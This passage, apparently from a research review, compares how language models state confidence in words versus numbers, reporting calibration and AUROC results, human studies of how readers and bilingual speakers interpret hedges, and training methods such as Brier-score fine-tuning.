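| Tuned models, answer shown as the model's own | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned models, answer shown as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

These errors are very large because the model had to give its confidence in all four options in turn, including those it would never have picked. Only a quarter of the options are right, so a model that chose "medium" every time would have an error of 0.25, which is lower than every average for percentages and phrases in the table except the last.

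The dictionary could also explain why phrases did better. If a model that would otherwise state 95% picks "high" from the list, the researchers count its confidence as 0.83. When most of the options are wrong, that 12-point reduction lowers the error by about as much as the gap in the tuned models between percentages (0.608) and phrases (0.501). The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would have shown whether the phrases were more informative or were only converted to lower numbers.

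### Confidence that ignores the answer

The last two rows of that table differ only in how the prompt presents the answer. In one version, the conversation shows the model giving the answer, and the user then asks about "your answer". In the other, the user supplies both the question and the answer. The models were more confident in the first version, by 16 points on average with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

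A model flattering the user would do the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was sure of it. In this experiment, the researchers had written the answer into the conversation, so that evidence was false. The effect also appeared with open questions and mathematics, although on the mathematics problems P(True) moved more than phrases did.

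Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers were presented as the model's own, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When they were presented as the user's, it averaged between 135% and 243%. A model can therefore be quite confident in one answer and nearly as confident in the other options, which may be why listing the candidates together works so well in Wang and Zhang's study.

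Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem when the answers really were the model's own. They tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models and asked two things that calibration leaves out. The first was whether confidence stays the same when the wording of the prompt changes but the answer doesn't. They rewrote the instructions ten ways and computed

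$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \text{average standard deviation of the confidence}$$

Stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA, so rewording hardly changed it.

The researchers also tested whether confidence changes when the answer does. For each question, they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how much more confidence differed between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest one. This excess was 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA for stated confidence, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True).

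High robustness is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since a model that always states 95% would score a perfect 1. If someone asks a chatbot the same question twice and gets two different answers, the stated confidence will probably be nearly the same for both, so it won't help them choose between the answers.

The usual measures can miss this completely. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator whose confidence depends only on how hard each question is, not on the answer given. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, which is better than nearly all the real results above.

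### Human text or later training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe two explanations for models' overconfidence. Xiong and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models imitate the way people express confidence. Other researchers attribute it to later training, because reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right. Base models can help decide between these explanations because they haven't had that later training.

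Much of the calibration error in token probabilities comes from the training that follows pretraining. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence, the average calibration error was 0.062 for base models and 0.193 for tuned models given the same plain prompt. Using the usual chat format raised the tuned models' error slightly further, to 0.220.

Stated confidence is different, because the base models were already overconfident. Their average error was 0.393 for percentages and 0.340 for phrases. Underconfidence can contribute at most 0.25 to either error, because a quarter of the options are right and a model that gave every option zero confidence would be wrong only about those. Overconfidence must therefore contribute at least 0.14 to the error for percentages and 0.09 to the error for phrases.

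Tao and colleagues' results for six sizes of Qwen3 also suggest that high percentages come before later training. Their tables allow a rough estimate of what the models claimed. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. (If it is sometimes underconfident, the true average is lower.) For the 30-billion-parameter model, this gives:

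| Version of Qwen3-30B | Accuracy | ECE, number | Implied average confidence | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.4% | 0.324 | 93% | 0.637 |
| Tuned | 66.2% | 0.264 | 93% | 0.733 |
| Tuned, reasoning first | 86.1% | 0.068 | 93% | 0.794 |

The calibration error fell by almost four fifths, apparently because the model's accuracy rose towards its stated confidence, which stayed at about 93%. On harder questions, the same model would probably look badly overconfident again. The rise in AUROC is a more genuine improvement, since it means that lower stated confidence became a better sign of a wrong answer.

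The two studies seem to disagree about whether later training improves the calibration of models' percentages. Tao and colleagues found that calibration error fell after this training at all six model sizes, from an average of 0.445 to 0.397. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it rose in all six of their models, including Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, two sizes that Tao and colleagues also tested.

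The most likely reason is that Tao and colleagues asked about the answer the model had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option. A tuned model that expresses high confidence in any answer presented as its own will do badly when most of those answers are wrong, but much less badly when it has chosen the answer itself. In both studies' results, token probabilities were less well calibrated after later training. Tao and colleagues write that this training improved all three of their measures, but in their tables the calibration error of the token probabilities rose at every model size, from 0.356 to 0.410 on average.

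So later training can't be the only source of overconfidence in stated percentages, although it makes models more willing to stand by whatever they appear to have said. This supports the imitation explanation somewhat but doesn't prove it. A base model's training text may include a good deal of chatbot output, so the model could be imitating other models rather than people. None of these studies measured how confident people are when they write a percentage beside an answer, or how often they are right.

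### When each form does better

For a strong model, a number is usually at least as informative as a phrase, and more informative still if the model has to divide its confidence among several answers. A single percentage from a small model may be almost useless for predicting its errors. Having a judge score the small model's wording predicts them better, but some of that accuracy probably comes from the judge.

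Small models may also be largely insensitive to confidence expressed in words or numbers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) inserted "possibly", "certainly" or "I'm x% confident that" into factual statements and checked whether the models' token probabilities changed. Larger models began to adjust to these cues, but smaller ones did not. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, which is still fairly small.

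Asking a model more than once helps more than choosing between words and numbers. In Wang and Zhang's study, combining five replies raised the AUROC of both phrases and single numbers by about 0.09, while the two forms differed by about 0.02. Tao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B each question ten more times and measured how often its answers agreed. This agreement had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.689 for the model's percentages and 0.705 for its wording. But repeated asking takes several times as much computation, and a chatbot user normally sees only one reply.

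The three comparisons disagree partly because they handled words differently. One had another model score free text, one used a list of phrases with values from earlier research, and one used a list with equally spaced values. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by asking for a word and a number about the same answers, in separate conversations so that neither influences the other. They would use half of the questions to measure how often the model is right when it gives each phrase or percentage. When scoring the other half, they would replace each phrase or percentage, such as "likely" or "95%", with its measured accuracy.

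This would remove most of the calibration error from both forms and leave the difference in discrimination. The researchers could then apply the same values to a new subject. GPT-5's hedges did badly on that test in Liu and Cohan's study. Its percentages might do no better, especially if it gives the same high number however hard the questions are.

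## What readers take from hedges, and what honest reporting requires

A hedge can match a model's confidence perfectly and still fail, because readers have to judge from the text how far to trust the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well readers do this. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They showed 122 Americans the questions and the models' explanations, but not the confidence, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

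| Model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities contained useful information, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, but this may partly be due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. A reader who reasonably believed that chatbots usually do better would look overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the low AUROC, since a wide range of difficulty should have made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

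In a second experiment, the models began their responses with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some responses included a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), some a short one (24 to 34 words), and some only the hedge and the answer. The hedges strongly affected the 179 readers, whose confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although long explanations made them no better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may contribute to this problem, because people tend to prefer longer explanations.

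Asking a model to hedge sometimes changed its argument too. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, so readers of that version saw a bad argument as well as a hedge.

The second experiment paired hedges with answers regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate hedging, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the hedge matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low confidence. In those ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a model whose hedges were consistently reliable, and people who did might learn to pay more attention to them.

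Readers judged the model better, but their own answers did not improve. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A hedge can warn readers that an answer is doubtful, but they still need a way to find a better one.

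### The same hedge in another language

How much a hedge lowers people's trust depends partly on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They read only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

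People relied more on replies with any uncertainty marker, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. The researchers suggest that Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge is a weaker sign of how unsure they are. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese. When prompted to include markers, it used weak ones in 59% of its Japanese answers and strong ones in 80% of its Mandarin answers. A model can therefore follow a language's norms without making its readers more careful.

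Rathi and colleagues estimated an "overreliance risk" by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded replies by how often such replies were wrong. The figures for GPT-4o are:

| Language | People relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
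| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Nobody observed these risks directly. The reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from a general knowledge test, and multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. The risks also apply only to strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's answers in English. About 3 in every 100 English answers would therefore be strongly worded, wrong and relied on. The same calculation gives about 5 in 100 for German and at most 5 in 100 for Japanese, so Japanese has the highest risk per strongly worded answer, but not necessarily per question. A full comparison would also have to count wrong answers that people relied on despite a hedge.

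Answers with no marker may be a bigger problem. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, and models seldom use markers unless a prompt asks for them. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

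### Deciding from words or from numbers

People tend to prefer words when they state a probability and numbers when they receive one. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) call this a known paradox and say it arises because vague words protect a speaker's credibility if the forecast turns out wrong, while listeners want precision. But Ulmer and colleagues cite work in medicine and intelligence analysis in which speakers preferred numbers, especially when more was at stake.

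Bodenberger and Thommes tested whether people decide differently when a chance is given in words instead of numbers. They gave 200 British adults lottery tickets that could win 200 pence, and told 51 of them the chance of winning as a number and the other 149 in words from the climate panel's scale. Each person named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket, and a computer made a random offer. If the offer was higher than the price, the person sold the ticket for the amount offered. Otherwise they kept it. The best strategy is to name the ticket's true worth, because a higher price risks losing a good offer and a lower one risks selling for too little.

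| Chance, as a number | Chance, in words | Expected value | Average price, number | Average price, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | exceptionally unlikely | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25% | unlikely | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50% | about as likely as not | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75% | likely | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99% | virtually certain | 198p | 173p | 163p |

Even among people who took the phrase to mean roughly the intended number, words lowered the price by 14 pence for "about as likely as not" and 23 pence for "likely". Misunderstanding the words therefore does not explain the lower prices in the middle of the table. The researchers attribute them to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. Someone whose best guess for "likely" is 75% knows the speaker may have meant 60%.

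They also conclude that words made decisions less rational at high probabilities, because prices fell further below the expected value. But at 50%, words brought the average price closer to the expected value. The results are better evidence that words make people cautious than that words make them irrational. Even the evidence for caution is modest, because only two of the five differences were significant after the researchers accounted for translation.

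These prices help interpret the lottery choices that Wang and colleagues gave to language models, which had no human comparison. People sold "likely" tickets for about what the number group would have charged for a 65% chance, if its prices rise evenly between 50 and 75%. By the same method, they treated "unlikely" as about 16%. Qwen2.5-32B also treated "likely" as 65%, and GPT-5-Mini treated it as 50%, but both treated "unlikely" as about 3%. A human-like dislike of vague odds could therefore explain much of the models' low values for "likely", but probably not those for "unlikely". (The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough.)

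Describing a risk in words rather than numbers can make people expect harm more. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of health leaflets, pooled ten comparisons and found that people judged side effects more likely when they were described in words. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* reports a similar effect in five of eight studies. A likely cause is that laypeople take "common" to mean a much higher frequency than it does on European drug labels.

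### Three standards of honest reporting

Honest wording could mean wording that matches the model's intrinsic confidence, matches how often the model is right, or leaves the reader with the right probability. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a drug will cause a rash, and 30% of patients do get one. If the model always uses "unlikely" for 30%, its wording fits both its confidence and the facts. But the average layperson takes "unlikely" to mean about 18%. A patient who reads it that way and accepts a risk of up to 25% would take the drug, but would refuse it if they knew the real risk.

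| | Model's confidence | True rate | Model's wording | Reader hears | Fits confidence | Fits accuracy | Reader is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different meanings | 30% | 30% | "unlikely", used for 30% | 18% | yes | yes | no |
| Two errors that cancel | 30% | 18% | "unlikely", used for 30% | 18% | yes | no | yes |
| Confident mistakes | 95% | 60% | "almost certain", used for 95% | 95% | yes | no | no |

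The result in the first row depends on whose meanings the scorer uses. If the scorer uses human meanings, "unlikely" matches neither the model's confidence nor the true rate, so the same sentence fails all three standards. Nobody has shown that models use "unlikely" for 30%, although they tend to read the word as a higher probability than people do.

Words alone can't give every reader the right probability. People interpret "unlikely" so differently that even a word that matches the average reader's interpretation misleads many others. Long explanations and the conventions of a particular language can also mislead readers who match the word to the right probability.

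Giving readers the right belief can also conflict with reporting the model's confidence accurately. If readers tend to ignore hedges, a model could compensate by sounding less sure than it is. Most readers might then end up closer to the truth, but anyone who took the model literally would be misled. Readers who noticed the habit would have good reason to discount its hedges even more.

Developers' guidelines mostly address the first two standards. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence. OpenAI comes closer to the third standard in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, where it advises models to mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. Neither document gives words such as "unlikely" a fixed numerical range.

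### Should models hedge like people?

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate some human ways of conveying uncertainty, which they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". They reason that people will treat chatbots somewhat like human speakers whatever developers do, and will interpret their hedges accordingly. They want models to use hedges consistently, adapt to the user and explain why they are unsure, but not to seem more human. Most current research does little of this. In the 53 papers they reviewed, 61% of methods expressed confidence as numbers, and only 19% worked it naturally into the text of the answer.

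Ulmer and colleagues also defend vagueness. They argue that a model often has no reliable probability to report, and that "65%" may suggest more knowledge than it has, while "probably" conveys that the estimate is rough. But numbers can also convey roughness. Ulmer and colleagues themselves note that people treat multiples of five as approximate, and a model can give a range such as 50 to 80% when its estimate is very uncertain.

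The opposing view is that a model used by millions of people should give numbers and keep the meaning of any probability word fixed. Bodenberger and Thommes recommend that AI systems give numbers. The argument for fixed meanings is that users can't learn a chatbot's habits as they would a friend's, especially if its developer replaces the model every few months. Since the developer would have to define the words for only one speaker, it could publish what each word means and check that the model uses it that way.

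Imitating people can also give models unwanted human habits. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions while giving them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words only, in numbers only or not at all. When they addressed someone of much higher rank, such as a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. Calibration also varied widely between roles on the same questions. People hedge more to their superiors too, but a human listener usually knows the speakers' relationship, whereas a chatbot's role may come from instructions that the user never sees.

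People don't necessarily use published definitions of probability words. The NATO officers who knew Kent's scale did not follow it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, likewise point out that guidelines linking words to numbers are often ignored. Numbers avoid this problem, but a precise number doesn't help if the model gives 95% for nearly everything.

The two sides are fairly close on consistency. Ulmer and colleagues want a model to use similar expressions for similar probabilities across conversations, as individual people tend to do, and that is already close to giving each expression a fixed meaning. The harder disagreement is about whether a model should adapt its wording to the user. If a chatbot told a patient that a complication was "unlikely" and told the patient's doctor that it was "a real possibility", each description might suit its reader, but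 the patient and doctor could easily conclude that they had been given different estimates. It would be safer to give both the same number and adapt the explanation to each reader.

According to studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge is more resilient. The risk of losing credibility helps keep human speakers honest. A chatbot that copies human wording doesn't face a comparable penalty for each confident mistake, so its training has to penalize those mistakes.

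### Training models to report their confidence

A ranking of good and bad answers isn't enough to teach a model when to hedge. The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose these score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a chance p of being right. Its average score is 4p for a confident answer, 1 + 2p for a hedged one and 2 for no answer. A confident answer scores best when p is above 0.5, and no answer scores best when p is below 0.5, so training on these points wouldn't reward hedging over both alternatives. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, hedging is best when p is between 0.5 and about 0.83.

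Training a model to state the right number requires more care. A scoring rule sets a penalty based on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, and it is "proper" if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. Not every sensible-looking rule is proper. Suppose an answer has a 67% chance of being right, and the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence p and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

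$$0.67(1-p)+0.33p = 0.67-0.34p$$

which is lowest when the model claims 100%. Squaring the distance fixes this, because the expected penalty becomes

$$0.67(1-p)^2+0.33p^2 = (p-0.67)^2+0.22$$

which is lowest at 67%. This squared penalty is called the Brier score.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to language models. Before a model writes a percentage, it assigns some probability q_i to each whole number i from 0 to 100. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

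$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Minimizing this penalty moves the model's probability towards the percentage closest to its real chance of being right. Training requires only a record of which answers were right, so nobody has to supply that chance. The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. The table gives averages over all five datasets.

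| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

All three models improved on both measures, but Qwen still had a calibration error of 0.42 on HotpotQA itself. The proof that the rule is proper shows where the penalty is lowest, but doesn't guarantee that training reaches that point.

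Training on numbers also improved how the models expressed confidence in words. When Llama had to choose "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, its average AUROC rose from 0.572 to 0.651. When asked to express uncertainty freely, it produced hedges such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o converted these hedges to percentages, whose average calibration error was 0.191 before training and 0.148 after it. On StrategyQA, however, the error rose from 0.110 to 0.172.

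It is unclear how far these gains extend to long conversations or larger models. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence training carries over partly to new subjects but not to different kinds of confidence task. A model trained to rate its confidence in single answers does not get better at picking which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. A low penalty also doesn't prove that the model has assessed its own answer, because confidence based only on the difficulty of the question can score very well, as Xia and colleagues' simulation showed.

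Training with a scoring rule teaches a model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy. To match it to intrinsic confidence instead, researchers can estimate that confidence, add a suitable number or hedge to each answer, and train the model on the results. Ulmer and colleagues list Eikema and colleagues (2025) among those who have done this. The method should help with a model that sounds sure of answers it keeps changing, but not with one that makes the same mistake every time, because the model would learn to state the mistake without hedging. The hedges should also match the probabilities that people assign to them in surveys, or readers will misunderstand them.

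Another method, LACIE, uses a second model to play a listener who accepts or rejects each answer. The first model learns from examples that reflect both whether the listener accepted the answer and whether the answer was right. This comes closest to the standard of leaving the reader with the right belief. Its weakness is that the listener is also a model, and a model's own knowledge affects how it interprets a speaker's hedges much more than a person's does.

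### Giving a number with the word

Developers can also change how a model expresses confidence without retraining the confidence itself. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* tells staff to put the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)". In the experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, people did not choose extreme values when the number came first. The guidance warns that this may not hold in languages with other conventions.

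Adding a number also seems to reduce people's exaggerated expectations of side effects. In two studies covered by *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions*, people expected side effects to be more likely and more severe when they were given words alone than when they were given words with numbers. There is less reason to add a word to a clear number. Of the two studies that compared words plus numbers with numbers alone, one found mixed evidence that the added words raised expectations and the other found no evidence that they did.

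The food safety guidance uses frequencies for the risk of an event and percentages for the experts' certainty about that estimate, which keeps the two separate. For example, experts might be "90% certain" that a virus would affect at most 3 in 10,000 sheep. A chatbot could similarly write that 1 in 100 people get a rash from a drug, and that it is 80% sure of this figure.

Stating both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't, such as a 20% chance of flooding and an 80% chance of no flooding, could counter directionality. Zhang and colleagues' test on models can't show whether this works, because giving both probabilities made their two prompts identical. None of the user studies above tested the format on people.

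The food safety guidance instead gives general readers only the more likely side, because "5% certain" sounds like mild support for a conclusion that the experts are 95% certain is false. More detailed versions then explain why the outcome might occur and why it might not. Giving only the more likely side works well for a scientific conclusion but less well for a serious risk. Someone who hears only that there is an 80% chance of no flooding may not think about insurance, so giving both sides seems better there, although this has not been directly tested.
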